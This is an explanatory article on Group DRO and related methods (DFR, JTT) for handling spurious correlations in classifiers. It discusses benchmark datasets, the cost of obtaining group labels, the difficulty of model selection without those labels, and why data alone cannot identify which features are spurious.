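# Group DRO's need for group labels, and what it costs to obtain them

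## Spurious correlations, groups and Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) is a method for training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training examples, while Group DRO splits the examples into groups and reduces the error of whichever group has the highest. Researchers use it mostly against spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in the training data and the classifier learns to rely on it, then fails on inputs where that pattern doesn't hold. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version in common use and tested it on bird photographs, celebrity portraits and pairs of sentences. Group DRO requires someone to label every training example with its group,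 and such labels rarely exist outside benchmark datasets.

### Three datasets

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues built for the purpose, in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They made the images by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes of open water or forest from another. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A classifier could therefore use the background alone and get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right and the other 240 wrong.

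CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, is less artificial. The usual task is to decide whether the person is blond, and gender is the misleading feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, which is 0.85% of all the images and about 6% of those showing blond people. In the training set, 98% of the men are not blond, while about a quarter of the women are blond, so gender predicts hair color much more reliably for men than for women.

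Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the full counts for both datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
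| CelebA | not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the validation and test images of Waterbirds, unlike the training images, half the birds in each class stand on water and half on land. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split to have enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They could do so only because they were making the images themselves. They could not do the same with CelebA, whose test set has 180 blond men, so a single image changes the accuracy on blond men by more than half a percentage point.

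The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of text. The classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and they used words such as "never" and "nothing" disproportionately often in contradictions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the training pairs with a negation word include 11,158 contradictions, 1,992 neutral pairs and 1,521 entailments.

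### Groups, and how to score them

The *class* $y$ is what the classifier should predict, such as waterbird or blond. The *spurious attribute* $a$ is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but that the classifier should not use, such as the background or the person's gender. A *group* $g = (y, a)$ is the set of all examples that share both. Two classes and two attribute values make four groups; MultiNLI, with three classes and negation either present or absent, has six. Waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and blond men are *minority groups*, which are small because their examples don't follow the usual correlation between class and attribute.

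Terminology varies between research communities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call a spurious attribute a confounder. They call reliance on it the Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

Overall accuracy hides high error on some groups. In slides for a talk on the same work, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) reported an ordinarily trained Waterbirds classifier's error by group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The average error was only 3%, because they weighted each group by its share of the training data, and landbirds on land make up 73% of that data.

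Two other scores show the failure. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest accuracy over all groups, here 60%. *Average group accuracy* (AGA) is the mean of the groups' accuracies, unweighted by group size, here about 83%. Most papers on Group DRO report WGA. Delzer and Bender use AGA as their main score, arguing that it requires no assumption about which group matters more.

### The objective

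Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the network and $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for its loss on an input $x$ of class $y$, a non-negative number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples. Now sort the examples by group, and write $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\hat L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss within it. The ERM problem becomes

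$$\min_\theta \; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \hat L_g(\theta).$$

Each group is weighted in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the total weight, so errors on them add almost nothing to the loss.

Group DRO puts a maximum where ERM has a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Because $P_g$ is unknown, training uses the average loss $\hat L_g(\theta)$ in place of the expected loss. The objective is the loss of the worst group and does not weight groups by size, so it is the same whether that group has 56 examples or 3,498.

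Group DRO takes its name from distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that minimize the worst expected loss over a set of distributions the classifier might be used on after training. A set of all distributions within some distance of the training distribution can include implausible ones, and training against those gives overly pessimistic models. Sagawa and colleagues used all mixtures of the groups, which for Waterbirds means the four kinds of image in any proportions. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixture that puts all its weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that maximum, so the search over infinitely many mixtures reduces to finding the largest of four group losses.

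*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out a limit of this choice. Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change after training, but it assumes that each group's own distribution stays as it was in the training data, and a few dozen images may represent their group badly.

### The algorithm, with one step worked out

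The obvious procedure would be to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues moved away from an earlier algorithm of this kind after observing instability in some settings. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and treats training as a contest between the weights and the parameters:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_g q_g\, \hat L_g(\theta).$$

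One round goes like this:

1. Compute the current loss of each group on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of a step size $\eta$ times its loss, $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta \hat L_g)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, with each group's gradient multiplied by its weight.

(The published pseudocode draws one group and one example at a time and raises only that group's weight before normalizing. The version above, which handles all groups in each round, is closer to what people run.)

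Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 0.25, and take $\eta = 1$ for simplicity. Let the losses be 0.1 for landbirds on land, 1.5 for waterbirds on land, 0.9 for landbirds on water and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. The exponentials are 1.11, 4.48, 2.46 and 1.22. Multiplying by 0.25 and normalizing gives new weights of about 0.12, 0.48, 0.27 and 0.13. Waterbirds on land, which have 1.2% of the weight under ERM, now have nearly half the weight in the gradient step. With the same losses in a second round, the weights would be roughly 0.04, 0.70, 0.21 and 0.05.

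In practice the losses change, because the gradient step emphasizes the group with the largest weight. Once another group has a higher loss, its weight begins to catch up. This takes time, because each weight depends on the sum of the group's past losses, not just the latest one.

The algorithm's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss is convex in the parameters, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The loss isn't convex for neural networks, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them comes from experiments.

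### Why a perfect fit defeats the objective

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, including minority groups. ERM and Group DRO then no longer differ, because the average loss and the worst group's loss are both zero and can't go any lower. Much the same happens when the fit is nearly perfect. Losses are never negative, so a group's average loss is at most $n/n_g$ times the overall average, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_g$ is the number in the group. This factor is about 86 for waterbirds on land, so an overall loss of 0.0001 caps that group's loss at 0.0086. Changing the group weights then has little effect, because there is hardly any gradient left to reweight.

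A network's fit on the minority groups may not carry over to new images. The network can classify most of the training images by their background and memorize the 56 exceptions, but memorizing them doesn't help it classify a new waterbird in a forest.

Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained to convergence with standard settings, using ResNet-50, a common image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. ERM and Group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group of the *training* data in all three datasets. On test data, WGA was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, 41.1% for both on CelebA, and 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for Group DRO on MultiNLI. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly at this stage, which is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI but less so for Waterbirds, where Group DRO is about 17 points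 ahead.

### Weight decay, early stopping and the size adjustment

The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tried two standard kinds of *regularization*, the general term for methods that limit how closely a model fits its training data.

Weight decay, or an $\ell_2$ penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to penalize large parameters. The usual value of $\lambda$ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001. The Group DRO experiments raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. With a penalty this strong, the network can't avoid making errors on the training data, and the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy under ERM fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on test images. Under Group DRO, it was 97.5% in training and 84.6% on test images. Regularization alone therefore hurts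 the minority groups, and it helps them only when combined with an objective that protects them.

Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the network has had time to memorize. The image networks trained for a single pass over the data, compared with 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA in the runs to convergence. BERT trained for three passes. On MultiNLI, only early stopping worked, since stronger weight decay had no effect on BERT or hurt it.

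Even then small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a handicap that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ is tuned. With $C = 2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation data, the formula adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient, but it changes which group counts as the worst. A small group now counts as the worst until its training loss is well below that of the large ones. In ERM the same term would add a constant to the total loss and have no effect on training. On Waterbirds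 the adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was about one point. At $C = 4$ the adjustment was too strong, so the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

### The original results

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ERM first and Group DRO second. The last row comes from a wider search over penalty strengths, stopping points and, for Group DRO on the image datasets, values of $C$.

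| Training regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best setting found | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

In the last row, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, but lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The CelebA figure has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as expected with so few blond men in the test set.

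A simpler use of the same group labels is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues found that this came fairly close to Group DRO on the image datasets, with a WGA of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below plain ERM. Some groups are harder to fit than others, and size alone is not enough to tell which. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the Group DRO solution among its minimizers, but Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to it.

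These results are from 2019, on networks of that period, and have long served as a reference point. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues still listed Group DRO at 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, using figures from earlier papers. But their ERM baseline on Waterbirds is 73.2%, well above the 60.0% and 63.7% in the original experiments. The apparent benefit of Group DRO depends quite a lot on how the ERM model used for comparison was trained.

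### Where the group label enters

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, write the training objective in a form that makes the dependence on labels plain:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{g_i = g\}\; \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's prediction for example $i$, and $g_i$ is that example's group label. The indicator $\mathbb{I}\{g_i = g\}$ equals 1 if the label is $g$ and 0 otherwise. The labels determine which losses go into which average, how large each $n_g$ is, which groups the maximum ranges over, which weight $q_g$ multiplies an example's gradient, and how large an adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ each group receives. The objective cannot be computed without the $g_i$, whereas ERM needs only inputs and classes. A wrong $g_i$ puts an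 example's loss into the wrong average, and in a group of 56 a few such errors are enough to matter.

The finished classifier takes only the input $x$, so it does not need the group label. Choosing $\lambda$, $C$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels for the validation data. (Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small group-balanced set, needs fewer labels.) A group label combines the class $y$, which any classifier's training set already includes, with the spurious attribute, which has to be obtained separately. For CelebA, Ghosal and Li put the number of images that need group labels at 182,637, which is all of the training and validation data.

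## Where group labels are used: training, model selection and testing

A project can use group labels in training, model selection and testing. Group DRO uses them in its training loss. In model selection, where the project chooses hyperparameters and a stopping point by a score on validation data, group labels allow it to compute WGA for every candidate model. In testing, they allow it to compute WGA for the final model. Authors who describe a method as working without group labels often mean only that training doesn't need them.

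Group labels on the test set don't affect the classifier, but researchers need them to tell whether a correction worked. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports several scores that depend on them. One is accuracy on the minority group, the group with the fewest training examples. This group usually has the lowest accuracy, but a method may improve it enough that another group becomes the lowest. Another score is the gap between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy on a balanced test set, in which the spurious attribute and the class are uncorrelated.

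WGA can also mislead when it is the only score. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models and found that those with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that are correct. A classifier can find more blond men by calling more people blond, but some of them won't be blond, which can lower precision. In a medical test, the same trade-off means more false alarms.

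### What each method needs

Without group labels, Group DRO can only treat each class as a group. When Yang and colleagues ran it that way, with no group labels for model selection either, its WGA on CelebA was 68.3%, about 20 points below the original result with full group labels. DFR needs only a small group-labeled set, and Just Train Twice (JTT) uses group labels only to select a model.

Some methods reportedly need no group labels for either purpose. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) puts two earlier methods in this category: GEORGE, which clusters the features of an ordinarily trained model, and ExMap, which clusters its heatmaps. The paper adds its own method, a tree-shaped classifier called the neural classification tree.

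The table counts the labels that each method would use with the standard training and validation sets. Measuring WGA on the test sets takes another 5,794 labels for Waterbirds and 19,962 for CelebA, whatever the method.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in model selection | Total, Waterbirds | Total, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | all training examples | validation set | 5,994 | 182,637 |
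| DFR | validation set, for the last layer | same validation set | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| JTT | none | validation set | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| GEORGE, ExMap, neural classification trees | none claimed | none claimed | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row need some care, because published comparisons often use group labels even for methods designed to run without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that it selected the best checkpoint of every method by WGA, so that all methods had the same advantage. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the figures show what a method achieves when someone with group labels picks the checkpoint, and a user without labels may do worse.

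How much worse depends on how sensitive the method is to its settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) presents a method with two main hyperparameters. The difference in WGA between their best and worst values was about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars, another image benchmark. Many combinations came close to the best one, so the search isn't especially hard, but a user still needs some score to avoid the bad ones.

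### Deep Feature Reweighting

DFR is based on evidence that a network trained by ERM can learn the relevant features even when it classifies some groups poorly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a Waterbirds classifier by ERM. Its WGA was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. For a classifier trained without minority-group images, WGA rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had evidently learned to recognize the birds, but their last layers, which turn features into a class, gave too much weight to background features.

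DFR therefore keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Remove the last layer and record, for each validation image, the numbers that it would have received. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them.
3. Take all validation examples of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
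4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the 2,048 numbers. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

The penalty's strength is the only hyperparameter to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation set, compared seven strengths by WGA on the other half, then refitted on the whole set. The penalty matters because there are more features than examples. Without it, WGA on Waterbirds dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several fits helped most on CelebA, where WGA was 85% with one fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

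The reported size of the balanced set for Waterbirds is about 500 images. The two smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set of four groups has 532. For CelebA, the validation set has 182 blond men, which allows a balanced set of up to 728 images. Both figures understate the annotation work, because someone has to look through many other validation images to find the rare ones.

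A balanced set has equal numbers from every group, so the size of the smallest group limits the size of the set. With $k$ groups, the set has at most $k \cdot \min_g n_g$ examples. In CelebA, one more image of a blond man would add four images to the set, one from each group, while more images of blond women would not enlarge it. With only two images of blond men, the set would contain eight images from which to fit weights for 2,048 features.

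Repeating the rare images doesn't get around the cap very well. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on all the CelebA validation images, drawing from each group equally often, and got a WGA of 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. (The two experiments also fitted the layer in different ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.)

Group-labeled images seem to be more useful for retraining the last layer if the network hasn't already trained on them. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, enough for a balanced set of 5,548 images, but retraining the last layer on balanced training data gave a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 80.7%. The network had already fitted those men in step 1, so their features no longer resembled those of blond men it hadn't seen. When the researchers kept the blond men out of step 1 and used them only for the last layer, WGA rose to 89.0%.

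### Just Train Twice

JTT does without labels in training by treating an ordinary classifier's mistakes as a sign of minority-group membership. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM, but only for $T$ passes over the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
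4. Train the final model by ERM on the new set.

The last two steps amount to minimizing

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

On Waterbirds the best values were $T = 60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$. The error set then contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. That implies an error set of roughly 257 images, which copying increases to 25,700. The other 4,500 or so training images appear once each. The final model therefore trains mostly on the first model's mistakes, and about four in five of those aren't waterbirds on land. Many of the others come from groups that also need more weight, such as landbirds on water.

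Stopping the first model's training at the right time is essential because a network that fits its training data perfectly leaves the error set empty. Liu and colleagues found that WGA on Waterbirds was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. They chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate and the weight decay by WGA on the validation set, which is the step where JTT needs group labels.

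They also tested making this choice by average validation accuracy instead of WGA. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy, in percent, for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model.

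| Method | Waterbirds, selected by average accuracy | Waterbirds, selected by WGA | CelebA, selected by average accuracy | CelebA, selected by WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. In the same experiments, plain ERM selected by WGA reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Without validation labels, each of the three methods did worse than this. Selection by average accuracy usually led to weaker weight decay and longer training, the conditions under which a network memorizes minority examples.

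How many validation labels are enough? Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with smaller validation sets:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| 1/5 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| 1/10 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| 1/20 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images to label, but about 13 of them show waterbirds on land, the group that matters most, because the set was designed so that half its waterbirds stand on land. A random 119 images in the training proportions would include one or two. The CelebA result is more encouraging, because CelebA's validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set, and a twentieth of it contains about nine blond men. However, the search on CelebA covered few settings, and if a handful of candidates differ greatly in WGA, even a rough measurement may find a good one.

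Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled data should train on it as well as tune with it. Their results support this, since DFR gets 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA by training on the same validation labels that JTT uses only for model selection.

### How many validation examples a group needs

If the validation set contains only two examples of some group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 30% scores 100% with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. A model whose true accuracy is 80% scores 50% or less with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

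Searching over many settings makes this worse, because selection favors settings that scored well by chance. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method. If all 16 had a true accuracy of 30% on the group and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one scored 100% would be $1 - 0.91^{16}$, or about 78%. Real models tend to fail on the same images, so the true chance is lower, but the best score is still biased upward.

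Average group accuracy (AGA) reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With four groups, one of the two examples changes its group's accuracy by 50 points and AGA by 12.5 points. A model that happens to get that example right would outrank a model that is 40 points more accurate on another group with a thousand validation images, because those 40 points add only 10 to AGA.

For a group with $n$ validation examples and true accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.8$, it is 28 percentage points for two examples, 15 for seven and 3.5 for 133. Reducing it to 2.5 points requires 256 examples from that group.

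Delzer and Bender point out that the original papers often validated on data with plenty of minority examples, either by design or because the dataset was very large. In their own experiments, Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in the validation data, as it would be in most applications, and concluded that having few minority examples makes model selection unreliable.

With so few examples, it may be better to ignore the groups when selecting a model. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, compares selection by worst-group loss with selection by total loss. Selecting by worst-group loss lowered the worst-group loss in runs with 26,000 training points, but in runs with 260 it became unreliable and could leave the worst group with a higher loss than selecting by total loss did. The paper recommends total loss when validation data are limited. That advice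 is harder to follow under a spurious correlation, because total loss, though a steadier measurement, tends to favor the wrong model.

### Selecting a model without group labels

For example, suppose two classes are the same size and the background matches the class in 95% of the validation images. Model A looks only at the background, so it gets 95% of the images right and every minority-group image wrong. Model B ignores the background and gets 93% right in every group. Selecting by average accuracy would favor A, whose WGA is 0%, over B, whose WGA is 93%. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) argues more generally that a model that doesn't fully exploit the bias has lower validation accuracy, so if any hyperparameter setting makes a method behave like ERM, selection is likely to find it. The paper also proposes a score, PoU, that measures what a method loses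 in the worst case when it has no validation group labels. A value above 1 means that selection with labels would have produced a better WGA.

Yang and colleagues looked for selection rules that do better, using only the class labels that any validation set has. They recorded validation scores throughout training, let each rule pick a stopping point, and compared the resulting WGA with that of the best possible stopping point. The table shows how many points of WGA each rule lost, for the two datasets with spurious correlations among the six they report and for all six together. (MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs.)

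| Selection rule | CelebA | MetaShift | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the classes, which equals WGA when the classes are the only known groups. Selecting models by it loses 1.8 points on average, a small loss for a rule that needs no group labels, and Yang and colleagues call it surprisingly effective. However, the average is less informative about spurious correlations than it looks. Four of the datasets mainly have rare classes or rare attributes. On MetaShift, even selecting by overall accuracy loses only 1.9 points, so that dataset barely separates the rules. That leaves CelebA, where the loss is 5.0 points with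 a standard deviation of 6.3.

CelebA also suits the rule, because the rarer class, blond people, contains the worst group. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM classified 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men correctly, compared with at least 95% in both groups that aren't blond. Anything that raises accuracy on the blond class is likely to help blond men too. But blond men have little effect on the class's accuracy, since they are only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set. If accuracy on them rose from 47% to 89% and nothing else changed, the class's accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points.

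On Waterbirds, the usefulness of worst-class accuracy depends heavily on the make-up of the validation data. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of waterbirds on water right and 60% of waterbirds on land. In the standard validation set, where half the waterbirds are on each background, its accuracy on the waterbird class is 77.5%, and raising the 60% to 90% adds 15 points. In a validation set with the training proportions, the class accuracy starts at 93.2% and the same improvement adds 1.5 points. Worst-class accuracy works well on the standard set largely because the people who built that set knew the groups and balanced them.

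Selecting by worst-class accuracy fails in the example with models A and B. Model A gets 95% in both classes and model B gets 93%, so the rule selects A, as average accuracy does. Kirichenko and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier method that trains several last layers and picks one using the validation examples on which they disagree. The method needs no group labels, but its validation set must contain enough minority examples to produce the disagreements.

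Garg and colleagues try to replace the missing groups with inferred ones. Their neural classification tree splits each class into an easy branch, for training examples that the model at first classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. With two classes this makes four branches. They assign each validation image to the branch that the model predicts for it and take the lowest accuracy over the branches as a pseudo-WGA. They use this score to decide how deep the tree should grow, accepting a deeper tree only if its pseudo-WGA is no more than

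$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

below the best value so far, $p^\star$, where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation images in the worst branch. The allowance is meant to absorb sampling noise, but it shrinks to zero when $p^\star$ is 100%, even if the branch holds only two images.

They report that the pseudo-WGA follows the true WGA closely on their five benchmarks, but it may do so less well on other data. All examples in a predicted branch share a predicted class, so accuracy within a branch is a kind of precision, and Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tends to fall as WGA rises.

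## Why the data alone do not determine the groups

Garg and colleagues compute their pseudo-WGA from groups that they infer from inputs and class labels alone. No algorithm can do this reliably on every dataset, because several features may predict the class, and the inputs and class labels don't determine which of them is spurious. If an algorithm could, nobody would have to collect group labels.

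### Two features, two groupings

Take 1,000 training examples in two equal classes, with two binary features. Feature A agrees with the class in 90% of the examples and feature B in 80%, independently of each other given the class. That gives four counts:

| | B agrees with the class | B disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A agrees with the class | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| A disagrees | 80 | 20 | 100 |
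| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If A is the spurious attribute, the minority groups contain the 100 examples in which A disagrees with the class. If B is the spurious attribute, they contain the 200 in which B disagrees. Only 20 examples belong to both sets.

An ERM classifier would follow A whenever the two features disagree, since A is right in 180 of those 260 examples. The classifier Group DRO favors depends on how the groups are defined. If they are defined by A, a classifier that follows A gets 0% in the minority groups. One that follows B gets 80% in all four groups, which is the highest WGA possible using these two features. If the groups are defined by B, the best classifier follows A and gets 90% in all four. Training with Group DRO on groups defined by one feature therefore pushes the classifier toward the other feature.

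Suppose A is the bird and B is the background, and someone mistakenly groups the data by A. Group DRO then produces a classifier that relies on the background. Its measured WGA is still a respectable 80%, because WGA is computed on the same mistaken groups.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Without group labels, a training set is a sample of pairs $(x, y)$. The most an algorithm can learn from it is their joint distribution $P(X, Y)$.
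2. Whether a feature is spurious depends on facts outside that distribution, such as how the examples came about and which correlations will still hold where people use the classifier.
3. Two processes with different spurious features can produce the same joint distribution.
4. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases and so gives the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

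Only the third premise needs proof, and the example above supplies a case. Suppose the 1,000 examples came from two sources, 500 from each. In one history, A agrees with the class in 90% of the examples from both sources, while B agrees in 75% at one source and 85% at the other, so B is spurious because its link to the class is unstable. In another history, B agrees in 80% at both sources, while A agrees in 85% at one and 95% at the other, so A is spurious. Pooling the examples without recording their source gives the same four counts in both histories. More examples wouldn't help, because the proportions would still be identical.

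Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, built a counterexample of this kind and proved a general version. They use the word *environment* for a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, like the two sources here. An *invariant* feature is a direct cause of the class, so its relation to the class is the same in every environment, and they count all other features as spurious. (This is narrower than calling a feature spurious because the classifier should not use it.)

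The theorem assumes that the class is a function of the invariant features $X_v$ and independent noise. It also assumes that the input combines $X_v$ with the spurious features $X_s$ without losing information, and that the data mix several environments without labels. For any such $P(X, Y)$ there is then a different process that generates the same distribution but has at least one of the formerly spurious features among its invariant ones. With one feature of each kind, the proof comes down to writing the joint distribution in two orders:

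$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The left side draws the invariant feature first, then the class, then the spurious feature. The right side starts from the spurious feature, which now acts as the cause. With several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

The proof is short because the theorem allows any process, however implausible. For Waterbirds, the swapped process would have the background determine the class and the class determine what the bird looks like. Anyone would reject that process, but only by using knowledge about birds that is not in $P(X, Y)$. Methods without group labels may therefore still succeed on a given dataset, but any success depends on an assumption that the training data can't confirm.

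Lin and colleagues also tested this on colored digits. In CMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green, shape is the intended feature and agrees with the class in 75% of the training images, while color agrees in 85%. They also built MCOLOR, which has the same proportions in training but uses color as the intended feature. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the class in only 10% of the images.

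Of the four methods compared, ERM, LfF and EIIL were trained without environment labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which infers environments from the behavior of an ordinary classifier. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) used the true environment labels to find features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

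| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
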